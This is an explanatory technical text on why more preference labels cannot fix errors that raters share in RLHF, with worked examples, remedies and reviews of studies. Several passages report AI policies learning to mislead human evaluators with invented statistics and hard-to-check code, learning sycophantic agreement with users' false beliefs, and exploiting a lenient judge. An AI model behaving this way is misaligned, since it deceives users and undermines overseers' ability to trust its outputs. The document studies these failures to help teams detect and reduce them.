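More data doesn't remove shared errors, which are wrong choices that most raters make on the same kind of pair. On such a pair, the worse answer wins the majority vote, and collecting more votes only makes that result more certain. Random errors mostly increase the number of labels a team needs, but shared errors limit how good its model can get, however many labels it collects.

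### Why agreement can't reveal a shared error

Suppose raters choose independently, and each is right 85% of the time on 90% of pairs but only 30% of the time on the rest. Two raters will agree on 74.5% of pairs in the larger group and 58% in the smaller one, or about 73% overall. Stiennon et al. and Ouyang et al. reported agreement rates close to this for their raters.

With unlimited labels, the majority choice will be right on the first nine tenths and wrong on the last tenth. The agreement rate doesn't reveal this error, because raters agree as often at 30% accuracy as at 70%. Comparing a panel with another rater doesn't reveal the error either. In this example, the majority of three raters would match a fourth 79% of the time whether raters were right 30% or 70% of the time on the last tenth.

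The wrong reward model could even have higher held-out accuracy. A model that had learned the raters' preferences perfectly, including their mistakes, would match 83.5% of their choices, while one that always scored the better answer higher would match only 79.5%, because most raters would prefer the worse answer in the last tenth of comparisons.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *JudgmentBench*, a study of how lawyers judge AI-written legal work, that raters can agree closely because they respond to the same surface features, which may have little to do with quality. A reward model can learn a shared error when features like these distinguish the pairs where raters make it.

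Suppose the last tenth consists of pairs in which one answer admits to not knowing something and the other makes a confident claim with no basis. Since 70% of raters choose the confident claim, the Bradley-Terry formula scores it 0.85 points higher. If the answers differ in no other way that affects their scores, the policy that best balances score and penalty satisfies

odds of a baseless claim after training = odds before training × exp(g / β)

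where g is the gap in score and β again sets how strict the penalty is. If 10% of the starting policy's answers to such prompts contain a baseless claim, the share rises to 21% with β at 1, 38% with β at 0.5 and 77% with β at 0.25. If 70% of raters had chosen the honest answer instead, the share would have fallen to 0.4% with β at 0.25.

Overoptimisation usually happens because the reward model scores unfamiliar answers incorrectly. Here the reward model predicts the raters' judgments correctly, so a larger model or new comparisons from the same raters would not help.

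### Length, tone and flattery

When all raters share a bias toward the worse of two answers and that bias outweighs the difference in quality, most of them pick the worse answer. The table shows how often raters would pick the better answer under the Bradley-Terry formula if they treated the longer answer as half a point better than it is.

| Gap in quality | Better answer is longer | Better answer is shorter |
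|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92% | 82% |
| 1 | 82% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 67% | 43% |

The length bias reverses the majority only when the gap in quality between two answers is less than half a point. But as a policy improves, its answers get closer in quality, so the bias will decide more of the comparisons. A reward model that learns the bias will also favor longer answers on every prompt, including those where raters would have ranked the answers correctly.

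Length accounted for about five points of the win rate of Stiennon and colleagues' larger model, but not all of that was rater error, because longer summaries covered more of the post. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) reviews some research finding that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information, and other research finding that reward models score longer answers higher even when the extra text doesn't make them more helpful.

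In medicine, the preference for length may be riskier. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared AI answers about clinical cases and found that the preferred answers were systematically longer. Preference was also negatively associated with the qualities that matter most for safety, in both short and long cases. We would expect this pattern if raters shared an error, but the association doesn't show that length caused it.

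Reward models can favour either long or short answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five of them on school mathematics problems, using solutions that a language model had rewritten to be two or three times longer. One model, based on DeBERTa, picked the correct solution 83.7% of the time when it was the long one and 49.5% when it was the short one. When the researchers cancelled the length signal inside the model, its accuracy fell to about 46% in both cases, which suggests that it had relied mostly on length. The other four models were more accurate when the correct solution was short, and one of them scored 81.2% on short correct solutions and 56.2% on long ones. A team that corrects for a preference for long answers without checking that its model has one could therefore make the bias worse.

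There is less evidence on assertive tone. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* cites earlier work in which people approved flawed answers because the answers were assertive, but gives no effect size. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured how a model's language changed after RLHF. The share of answers that received the evaluators' top mark rose to more than 80%, a 48% increase. On political questions, weasel words increased by about 9.8% and empty rhetoric by 6.1%, while unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to mislead) rose by about 4% each. These figures describe the trained model and don't measure how strongly tone influenced any evaluator. Misleading language could also have increased as a side effect of something else the evaluators liked.

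Flattery is more clearly linked to the comparisons themselves. Researchers call a model sycophantic when it endorses a user's beliefs even if they are false. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues analyzed existing preference data and found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views.

Even a slight bias of this kind can have a large effect. Suppose 55% of raters prefer an answer that agrees with a user's false belief to an otherwise equal answer that corrects it. The learned reward gap is 0.2 points. With β at 0.1, a policy that agreed with such beliefs 20% of the time before training would do so 65% of the time afterward. If it had agreed 1% of the time, the same bias would raise that to 7%.

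In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a more general result that covers answers with many different scores. Training increases agreement with false beliefs if, among the starting policy's answers, agreement is positively correlated with exp(score / β). When training is light, this condition holds if agreeing answers score higher on average. When training is heavier, a few very high scores can matter more than the average.

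For example, suppose answers that correct the user all score 0, while 95% of answers that agree with the user score −0.5 and the other 5% score 3. Agreeing answers then score lower on average. If 20% of the starting policy's answers agree with the user, light training with β at 10 lowers that share to 19.5%. With β at 1 it rises to 28%, and with β at 0.5 it rises to 84%. A team could therefore see agreement with false beliefs fall in a short test, then produce a much more sycophantic model in the full run.

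Shapira and colleagues also ran experiments with several models and datasets, some with bias added deliberately. They report that reward gaps favouring agreement were common and that behaviour shifted in every configuration they considered. They trace the gap to the raters. A reward model that gives higher rewards for agreeing with false beliefs may therefore reflect its raters accurately, whereas a program that checks answers would give such rewards only if its designers had specified it wrongly.

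### Training a model to convince raters

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested whether training of this kind makes wrong answers harder for people to catch. In the question-answering task, a model was given questions from *QuALITY*, the reading test described earlier, each with the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. The model chose an answer and argued for it. Raters had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the article, which was about 5,000 tokens long. In the programming task, a model wrote a Python program to solve a problem, and raters had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could write their own tests and run the code. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

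The raters were better prepared than a typical crowd. The team hired 35 experienced readers for the questions and ten students with Python experience for the programs. It dismissed people who did poorly in a practice round, including some who simply agreed with the model, and paid the rest more for correct judgements.

The policies were Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek-Coder 7B, both small by current standards. The team first trained them on demonstrations, then used reinforcement learning with one of three rewards:

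- for question answering, a reward model trained on people's judgements of arguments for and against answers;
- also for question answering, a reward model trained on about 39,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two models' answers;
- for programming, a check of whether the program passed the two simplest tests.

The programming reward used no human labels, but the team designed it to imitate the raters, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. Its correlation with raters' judgements was 0.59, slightly below the correlation between two raters' judgements (0.63) and above the correlation between true correctness and raters' judgements (0.49).

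After training, raters approved more of the models' outputs, but the outputs were hardly more correct, as the table shows. The last row is calculated from the row above and assumes that raters judge independently and that every wrong output is equally convincing.

| | Questions, reward from judged arguments | Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
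| Raters' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that a rater approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Wrong outputs that a majority of 15 would approve | 24% → 89% | 40% → 95% | 5% → 43% |

Before training, a typical rater rejected more than half of the wrong answers in both question-answering tests, so a large enough panel would usually have caught them. After training, raters typically approved about two thirds of them, so a larger panel would have been more likely to approve them. On this calculation, training turned mistakes that more votes could have fixed into errors that raters shared. In programming, approval of wrong outputs stayed just below half. Real outputs probably vary in how convincing they are, so the change would be less sharp than the last row suggests.

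Raters don't seem to have become less careful. They used their full three minutes on questions before and after the model's training, and spent slightly longer on programs afterwards (558 seconds, up from 540). Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the test, made more errors after the training, so the increase wasn't due to a few gullible people.

The raters' comments help explain what changed. On one question about academic publishing, the trained model backed a wrong answer with invented statistics, and a rater cited them as a reason to agree. The starting models also invented evidence, but it was sometimes irrelevant, and they sometimes switched sides partway through an argument. The trained programming model wrote code with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters relied on running tests instead of reading it. In one example, its program passed every test the rater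 wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The starting model's program failed the rater's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

The team also trained models with true correctness as the reward. Correctness improved, and wrongly approved outputs rose much less than they had with the imperfect rewards. This supports the idea that the models learned to be convincing because the rewards were imperfect, though the test covered only 160 of the 250 questions in each task.

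The experiment doesn't show how much time limits contribute to shared errors. Every rater on a task had the same limit, and the judged arguments used for the first reward came from people with no time limit. Raters also judged one output at a time instead of comparing two, so the results may not carry over directly to comparisons.

### Criticism of the experiment

A more serious problem is that two of the three rewards could not depend on the truth. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that neither question-answering reward model received the article. Each received only the question, the options and the argument, so it could score only how good the argument sounded.

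The policy, too, was missing most of each article, because the code cut articles to about 480 tokens. When the critics asked GPT-4o whether the shortened text was enough to settle the question, the answer was no in about 86% to 88% of cases. A policy that can't work out the right answer can raise its reward only by arguing more persuasively. When the critics repeated the original training, each of their models gave a single letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

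They then reran the version based on Chatbot Arena with the full article available to both models. They also switched to Llama 3.1 8B, which can read longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original policy had stayed at around 50%. When they took away the full article again but kept the other changes, the policy learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the lost improvement, but the choice of model or prompt also affected the original result.

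The original team replied that they limited the information by design, because human evaluators often lack information too. This is a reasonable defence of the reward models, since a person reading 240 words per minute can read only about a fifth of such an article in three minutes and has to take much of the argument on trust. It is less convincing for the policy, because developers have no reason to hide most of an article from the model they are training. Chandna and colleagues also point out that the paper didn't mention these restrictions and presented its setup as standard practice.

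The critics have not shown that the effect disappears with people, because they reran one of the three tests and did not repeat the human study. For the programming test, they found that the experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs, but they didn't retrain that model. They accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in deployed systems trained on users' reactions.

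The human results still show that people can become worse at judging a model as training makes it more persuasive. But those models were trained on rewards with little or no access to the truth, so the results are weak evidence of how often ordinary preference learning does this. The rerun suggests that the effect depends heavily on whether the judge can check the answer. Given the article, a reward model trained on ordinary human preferences mostly rewarded correct answers.

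### When raters want different things

More data also can't settle a disagreement between people who want different things. Suppose 60% of raters prefer short answers and 40% prefer detailed ones, and each chooses consistently. A reward model will score short answers 0.41 points higher. If a policy started with an even mix and was trained with β at 0.1, it would then write short answers 98% of the time. A million more comparisons would make the estimate of the 60% more precise, but 40% of users would still get answers they don't want.

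Sometimes the reward model gives its highest score to a compromise that few raters would choose first. If 40% of raters want short answers, 35% want detailed ones and 25% want something in between, the middle option beats short answers by 60 to 40 and detailed ones by 65 to 35. It will therefore score highest, although three quarters of raters prefer something else.

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) simulated this kind of disagreement in a labelling task with 150 raters, 80% in one group and 20% in another. Each rater had some chance of labelling carelessly, and the groups held different opinions on some items. With five careful labels on an item that divided the groups, a majority vote would return the larger group's opinion 94% of the time. As divided items became more common, standard ways of combining labels remained accurate for the larger group but lost more of the smaller group's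 answers.

Their own method uses each rater's group to infer a separate answer for each group, while discounting careless labels. It recovered most of the smaller group's answers. Its estimates of how careful each rater was had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for a leading standard method. The standard method treats departures from the consensus as mistakes, so it can make careful members of a small group look careless. The simulation favours the new method, because everyone in a group holds the same opinion and the method is given each rater's group. Real groups are less uniform, and many preference datasets don't record who the raters were.

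### When raters have no settled preference

Some choices may not express a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on decades of survey research showing that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion. In a 1964 study, Philip Converse found that people's answers to some political questions were only weakly related to their earlier answers. A rater who must choose between two equally good greetings may also have no preference.

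Other preferences form while a person is answering, so they depend on how the question is worded. People choose differently when a treatment is described as having a 90% survival rate than when it is described as having a 10% death rate, although the two mean the same thing. People may also choose one option and then give the other a higher score. If such choices vary at random, they act like the random flips covered earlier. But if raters without a firm view all rely on the same cue, such as the length or order of the answers, their choices will look like a shared preference for that cue. Varying the order between raters cancels the effect of order but not of length.

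Raters may also interpret the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. Each rater could still answer consistently, so consistency checks would not reveal the problem. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the remedy depends on the cause. If people really want different things, developers might train models for different users, but if raters interpret the question differently, the instructions need to be clearer.

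Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether inconsistent answers affect results in PRISM and PluriHarms, two collections of human ratings. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The first figure could partly reflect chance, since removing raters from a close vote can reverse it even if their answers were random. The shift in average ratings is harder to explain by chance, and the researchers conclude that the inconsistency skews ratings in a particular direction. But inconsistent raters may also hold different views from others, so leaving them out could remove real opinions along with the noise. The data are ratings, and comparisons between two specific answers may be more stable. The researchers say that many comparisons with a clear difference in quality probably reflect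 real preferences.

### Choosing a standard

Whether a majority choice is an error depends on what developers want the comparisons to measure. Coyne notes that the wording of a question can imply a standard. Raters who answer "Given what you know, is this true?" give evidence about a fact, while those who answer "Would most people find this offensive?" judge public opinion. Raters who answer "Should the system be able to produce this?" decide on other people's behalf, and Coyne argues that they have the standing to do so only if they represent the wider population.

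The standard also affects how a team should combine the answers. Coyne considers a majority vote defensible for a question of fact, reasoning that many independent judges are more reliable than one. That reasoning requires each judge to be right more often than not, so it fails on pairs where raters share an error. For a question about public opinion, the answer is the share of people on each side, so a single verdict loses information.

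In the earlier example of the wedding-dress summaries, four raters chose the summary that covered more and three chose the more accurate one. The majority was wrong if developers care most about accuracy, but right if they care most about coverage. If developers want to know what readers prefer, nobody made a mistake, and the useful result is that readers were almost evenly split.

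## How can a team tell that raters are the limit, and what helps?

A team can usually tell whether raters are the limit by running four checks on a few hundred pairs. It collects several labels per pair, trains the reward model on different amounts of data, has experts decide a sample of pairs without a time limit, and gives raters more time on some pairs. More labels or better ways of combining them help reduce random error. To reduce errors that raters share, the team usually needs to give them something they lack, such as time, a source or a clearer question.

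### Four checks

The first check is to have several raters label the same pairs. Stiennon and colleagues did this routinely. They sent most comparisons to one rater but drew 10% to 20% of each rater's questions from a shared pool. In most batches, they also included comparisons between human-written summaries and summaries from a model trained only on demonstrations. A change in how often raters preferred one kind of summary would have meant their standards were drifting, but the rate stayed roughly constant.

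Next, the team trains the reward model on a quarter, a half and all of its labels, and tests each version on the same held-out pairs. If accuracy still rises with each doubling, more labels will help. If it levels off well below what a panel of raters achieves, the reward model may be too small or badly trained. If it levels off near the highest accuracy that the raters' agreement allows, the model has learned nearly everything these raters can teach it, possibly including their mistakes.

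Gold labels are the only way to find those mistakes. Experts with no time limit decide these labels for a sample of about 200 pairs, working separately before they discuss their disagreements. The team then compares the experts' labels with the raters' majority choices, because a majority vote removes much of the random error.

Finally, new raters judge some of the same pairs, half with the usual time limit and half with much more time. The group with the usual limit is needed because some of the original majorities were wrong by chance, and a second vote would tend to correct those even without extra time.

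| Check | Too few labels | Random error | Shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several labels per pair | A panel predicts another rater better than the reward model does | Raters often disagree, but a panel predicts another rater better than one rater does | No reliable sign |
| Accuracy against number of labels | Still rising | Rising slowly towards a low limit | No reliable sign |
| Gold labels | The majority is usually right | Single raters are often wrong, but the majority is usually right | The majority is often wrong on one kind of pair |
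| More time | Little change | Raters may improve a little on most pairs | The majority changes if haste was the cause |

Too few labels and random error often occur together, because noise raises the number of labels a team needs.

### An invented project

Suppose a company is training a model to answer questions about income tax, and users complain that its answers are often wrong. The company has 40,000 comparisons, each labeled once by a crowd worker who had three minutes.

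In a sample of 500 pairs with five labels each, two raters agree about 67% of the time, and the majority of three raters matches another rater 72% of the time. We would expect these rates if every pair were equally noisy, and they imply that no reward model could match more than about 79% of single labels.

The company's reward model matches 73% of labels after training on 10,000 comparisons, 75% after 20,000 and 76% after 40,000. Even unlimited labels would add only about three points, so a shortage of labels is not the main problem. Neither is random error, because the reward model has already averaged most of it out.

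Experts then decide which answer is better in 200 of the pairs. If all errors were random and each rater was right 79% of the time, the majority of five would be wrong on about 14 pairs, but it is wrong on 35. In 25 of those, the majority's choice confidently gives last year's limit for a deduction. The sample has 30 pairs with an outdated figure, and raters choose the better answer in those only 30% of the time, compared with 80% in the rest.

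Five new raters judge each of the 30 pairs in three minutes and are right 30% of the time. Five others get 12 minutes and are right 34% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance. A third group gets three minutes and a link to the current tax tables, and is right 82% of the time. The raters share an error caused by missing information, and another 40,000 comparisons made in the old way would not fix it. The company learned this from about 3,000 crowd labels and 200 expert verdicts.

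If accuracy had instead climbed from 62% to 68% over the same range, and the majority had been wrong on only 14 pairs, the company would have needed more labels or less noisy ones.

### More pairs or more labels per pair

When rater errors are random, a training budget is usually better spent on new pairs than on repeated labels. In Stiennon and colleagues' project, taking the majority of three votes raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. If the researchers were right, the majority vote is worth about 1.5 single labels under the rule for noisy labels, but it costs as much as three. Three single labels on different pairs would be worth about twice as much for the same cost, and would show the reward model a wider range of answers.

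Repeated labels make more sense for a test set, or when suitable pairs are scarce. But precise estimates require many labels. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* that estimating a pair's vote share to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence takes 81 to 97 labels when the true share is between 30% and 70%.

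A team can also have raters compare more answers to each prompt in a test set. In simulations with a fixed number of noisy comparisons, Wen and colleagues found that more answers per prompt made the test better at predicting the results of best-of-n selection, though the benefit soon shrank. The extra answers made little difference for reinforcement learning.

Another way to use scarce human time is to have raters pick the best of N answers, which *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) recommends because each training pair then contains a stronger preferred answer. The paper says this takes at most log₂ N comparisons, but log₂ N is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament. Finding the best of eight answers takes seven comparisons over three rounds. The extra effort can still be worthwhile for images, which people can compare at a glance, but it is harder to justify for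 long texts.

### Giving better raters more weight

A team that knows who supplied each label can give the better raters more say. If raters vote independently on a pair, the best weight for each vote is

weight = log(q / (1 − q))

where q is the rater's accuracy. A rater who is right 90% of the time outweighs five raters who are right 60% of the time, but not six.

It is hard to estimate q without gold labels. Dawid and Skene's 1979 method starts with a guess at the right answers, uses it to estimate each rater's error rates, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats. This requires several labels per item. Ghiasvand and colleagues avoid that by comparing each rater with the model in training. In simulations with three raters of varying reliability, their method beat ordinary fine-tuning in 152 of 162 configurations, by an average of 5.0 percentage points. These were classification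 tasks, so the gain for comparisons could differ.

A more direct approach is to hide golden questions, which have known answers, among the ordinary pairs. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, study a company that pays raters a bonus for doing well on them. They conclude that the questions should have nearly certain answers and look like ordinary work. In an experiment with paid online participants, such questions revealed raters' behavior better than the standard attention check, which tells people to select a particular option. But golden questions of this kind mainly catch carelessness, so a careful rater who doesn't know this year's deduction limit would pass.

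### Why filtering helps some projects and not others

Stiennon and colleagues found that removing doubtful data generally made their reward models less accurate. Low-confidence labels improved accuracy less than other labels did, but they still helped. Leaving out the raters who agreed least with others didn't help either.

Lin and colleagues report gains from filtering Anthropic's comparisons. They trained a reward model on all the data, measured the gap between its scores for the two answers in each pair, and trained a new reward model on only the pairs with the widest gaps. Keeping the top 40% to 60% of pairs raised the final policies' win rates, as judged by GPT-4, from 65% to 70% for one model, from 80% to 90% for another and from 64% to 75% for a third. These are the best results from several cut-offs, so a team that has to choose one in advance should expect somewhat smaller gains.

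The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Stiennon and colleagues measured reward-model accuracy, which filtering hardly changed in Lin and colleagues' experiment either. However, the new reward models in that experiment gave more widely separated scores. Wider gaps can speed up reinforcement learning even when the ranking is no better (see the earlier section on policy training), and this may account for some of the gain.

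Whether filtering helps also depends on the quality of the weaker labels, and a small difference can decide it. Suppose a team has 1,000 labels that are 80% accurate, which are worth 360 error-free labels under the rule for noisy labels. If it adds 1,000 labels that are 60% accurate and treats them all alike, average accuracy falls to 70% and the set is worth 320. If the added labels are 65% accurate, the set is worth 405. Stiennon and colleagues had trained their raters and dismissed the worst, so their weaker labels were probably still worth keeping. Anthropic had supervised its crowd workers much less.

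In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data. They used direct preference optimisation to train Llama 3 8B on four datasets, then scored its answers with a separate reward model. The most successful method removed a pair if more than half of six public reward models favoured the rejected answer. The table shows average scores, with the last column for a training formula that assumes some labels are wrong.

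| Dataset | No cleaning | Remove suspected errors | Reverse suspected errors | No cleaning, noise-corrected formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's comparisons | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 | 4.24 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 | 3.66 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 | 4.90 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 | 5.81 |

Removing the suspect pairs worked better than reversing their labels on every dataset. When Yeh and Li read 50 of the pairs that the vote had flagged in HelpSteer2, they found many poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no information about the products. Answers to such prompts are unlikely to teach the model much, however they are labeled. Some of the benefit therefore came from removing poor prompts, which Stiennon and colleagues' filters did not target.

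The scores may favour this method, because reward models chose the data and another reward model judged the result. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) reports that 16 of the top 20 models on the RewardBench leaderboard shared a base model or had very similar training data. If the judging model has the same biases as the models that chose the data, removing pairs that conflict with those biases will raise the score without necessarily making the answers better.

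Filtering by score gap also discards close pairs, which can be the most informative to label. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) recommends labelling pairs whose predicted scores are close, and doing more of the labelling in early rounds. That advice comes from experiments with a simulated rater, where every pair was assumed to take the same effort to judge. People find close pairs harder to judge, so the advantage could shrink or disappear with human raters.

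### Noise-resistant losses

A team can also keep all its labels and change the penalty used in training, known as the loss. The ordinary Bradley-Terry penalty keeps growing as the model disagrees more strongly with a label, so a wrong label on an obvious pair has a large effect. Nishimori and colleagues instead use symmetric losses, which satisfy

ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) = K

Here z is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's, and K is a constant. One example is ℓ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(z)), which never exceeds 1. If raters flip a share ε of their choices at random, the average loss becomes

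(1 − ε)ℓ(z) + εℓ(−z) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(z) + εK

The flips shrink the loss and add a constant, but the same scores minimise it as long as ε is below 50%. However, this loss discards the strength of a preference. With unlimited data, minimising it pushes the scores as far apart as possible whether 55% or 95% of raters prefer the first answer.

Results on real labels are much weaker than the theory suggests. The noise-corrected formula in the table above worked for Chowdhury and colleagues on artificially flipped labels, but it did worse than ordinary training on all four of Yeh and Li's datasets. Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared reward models built from Gemma 2 27B and found that every version with a modified loss had a lower average score than the original, though they caution that this covers only one family of models.

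*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) reports better results from a different change, training reward models as ordinary classifiers. At simulated error rates from 5% to 38%, these models consistently did better than Bradley-Terry models trained on the same number of labels. But simulated raters make the kind of errors that these methods assume, and real raters may not.

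### Helping raters to see a shared error

The tax company's best remedy was a link to the right table. Liu, Zeng and colleagues applied the same idea to a large project. Their raters had to use a search engine to check factual claims and have a language model run any code before judging whether it worked. They could consult AI models but had to make the decision themselves. The resulting reward models scored well on seven benchmarks, but those scores reflect the whole process and don't measure how much the tools improved each rater's accuracy.

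A model could also write a critique of each answer for raters to read, such as "this limit is last year's". Suppose it catches the outdated figure on 70% of the affected pairs and most raters then choose correctly. Since 15% of all pairs are affected, this corrects the majority verdict on 10.5% of all pairs. But if the model raises a convincing false objection on 10% of the other pairs, it makes the majority verdict wrong on 8.5% of all pairs, and the net gain is only two points. Every rater reads the same critique, so a persuasive mistake can lead them all to the same error. A team should test critiques on its gold sample by showing them to only half the raters, and count the verdicts they make wrong as well as the ones they correct.

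Discussion between raters helps most when someone who spots an error can prove it. If each of three raters has a 30% chance of noticing the outdated figure and they vote separately, the majority is right 22% of the time. If anyone who notices can convince the other two, the group is right 66% of the time. When the error is harder to prove, the other two may talk the rater who noticed it out of a correct judgment. So high agreement after discussion, such as the 95% among Stiennon and colleagues' researchers, doesn't by itself show that a group is right.

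Discussion takes several people's time for each verdict, so it suits gold labels and improving the instructions better than labelling a whole training set. Stiennon and colleagues also had raters write down what they understood from each summary before seeing the original post. This exposed ambiguities that a rater who already knew the story might have missed.

### Splitting a judgement into criteria

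Raters can agree almost perfectly when each question is narrow enough. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 200 professional tasks, such as preparing a report from maps and spreadsheets. For each task, an expert wrote an average of 71 pass-or-fail criteria that state exactly what to look for, such as a particular value and the allowed margin of error. When three experts graded the same work on 50 of the tasks, any two of them agreed on 99.8% of criteria. The experts in GDPval, who gave overall preferences, agreed 71% of the time.

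The person who wrote the criteria, rather than the graders, made the hard judgements. She decided what a good report must contain, worked out the correct values and chose how much each criterion counts. If she got a value wrong, all three graders would mark the work against it and still agree with each other. A second expert reviewed each task, which should catch some of these mistakes, but the 99.8% doesn't measure how many remain. The team also calculated that figure on criteria with higher weights, to focus on substantive requirements.

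An expert spent three to eight hours on each task, including assembling the files, solving the task and writing the criteria. The effort is worthwhile when a team will grade many answers to the same task, but not when every prompt is new and has only two answers.

The weights can also hide a serious failure. Each criterion is worth 1 to 5 points, and an average task has about 187 points. A report that fails only one 5-point criterion still scores about 97%, even if that criterion concerned the figure the whole recommendation depends on. A policy trained on this reward would gain little by fixing the error, and nothing by improving anything the author left out of the criteria.

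A better test of the criteria would be to have two experts write them independently for the same tasks, then check whether both sets rank the same answers in the same order. Any differences would show where the criteria depend on the judgement of the expert who wrote them, which the graders' near-perfect agreement cannot show.

### AI judges as raters

An AI judge can replace raters and label more pairs than any team could afford to have people label. Liu, Zeng and colleagues collected 40 million pairs and trained on 26 million of them, and people verified only a small part of the data. Their 8-billion-parameter reward model based on Qwen3 averaged 79.3 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model they tested, which had 70 billion parameters.

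Human mistakes can spread through their process. When the reward model contradicts a human gold label, the system finds up to eight similar pairs, and a group of language models labels them, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples. This corrects a weakness in the reward model if the gold label was right, but may produce new labels that repeat the mistake if it was wrong. In a later stage, the system keeps pairs without rechecking them when the reward model is confident in the existing label, so an error the reward model has already learned can pass through.

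Using several judges helps when their mistakes differ. Yeh and Li found that GPT-4o alone was a worse filter than a vote of six reward models, partly because it had to choose one answer even when both were harmful. The six models tended to split on such pairs, so those pairs were more likely to be removed. But judges trained on the same preferences will share some errors, and the earlier finding that AI judges agree with crowd workers more often than with experts suggests that more AI judges won't always add expert knowledge.

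How well agreement with human raters tests a judge depends on how accurate the raters are. As with reward models, a company that validated its judge on crowd labels would favour one that repeats the raters' mistakes, such as the outdated tax figures.

MKA provides a stronger test because its expert graders agreed closely. Its AI judge matched them on 96.2% of criteria. The judge passed 7.1% of the criteria that most experts had marked as failed, and failed 2.1% of those they had marked as passed. Many of the wrong passes came from leniency, such as giving credit for a correct figure mentioned in passing when the report's final answer was different. During training, a policy could learn to exploit this by mentioning several possible figures. The test also covers only criteria that an expert had already written, so it doesn't show whether the judge could write them itself or choose between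 two answers without them.

A judge that makes no mistakes on 200 randomly chosen gold pairs could still have a true error rate of about 1.5%, which may be enough for a policy to exploit. The team should therefore add pairs of the kinds most likely to fool the judge, and collect new gold labels on the policy's own answers during training.
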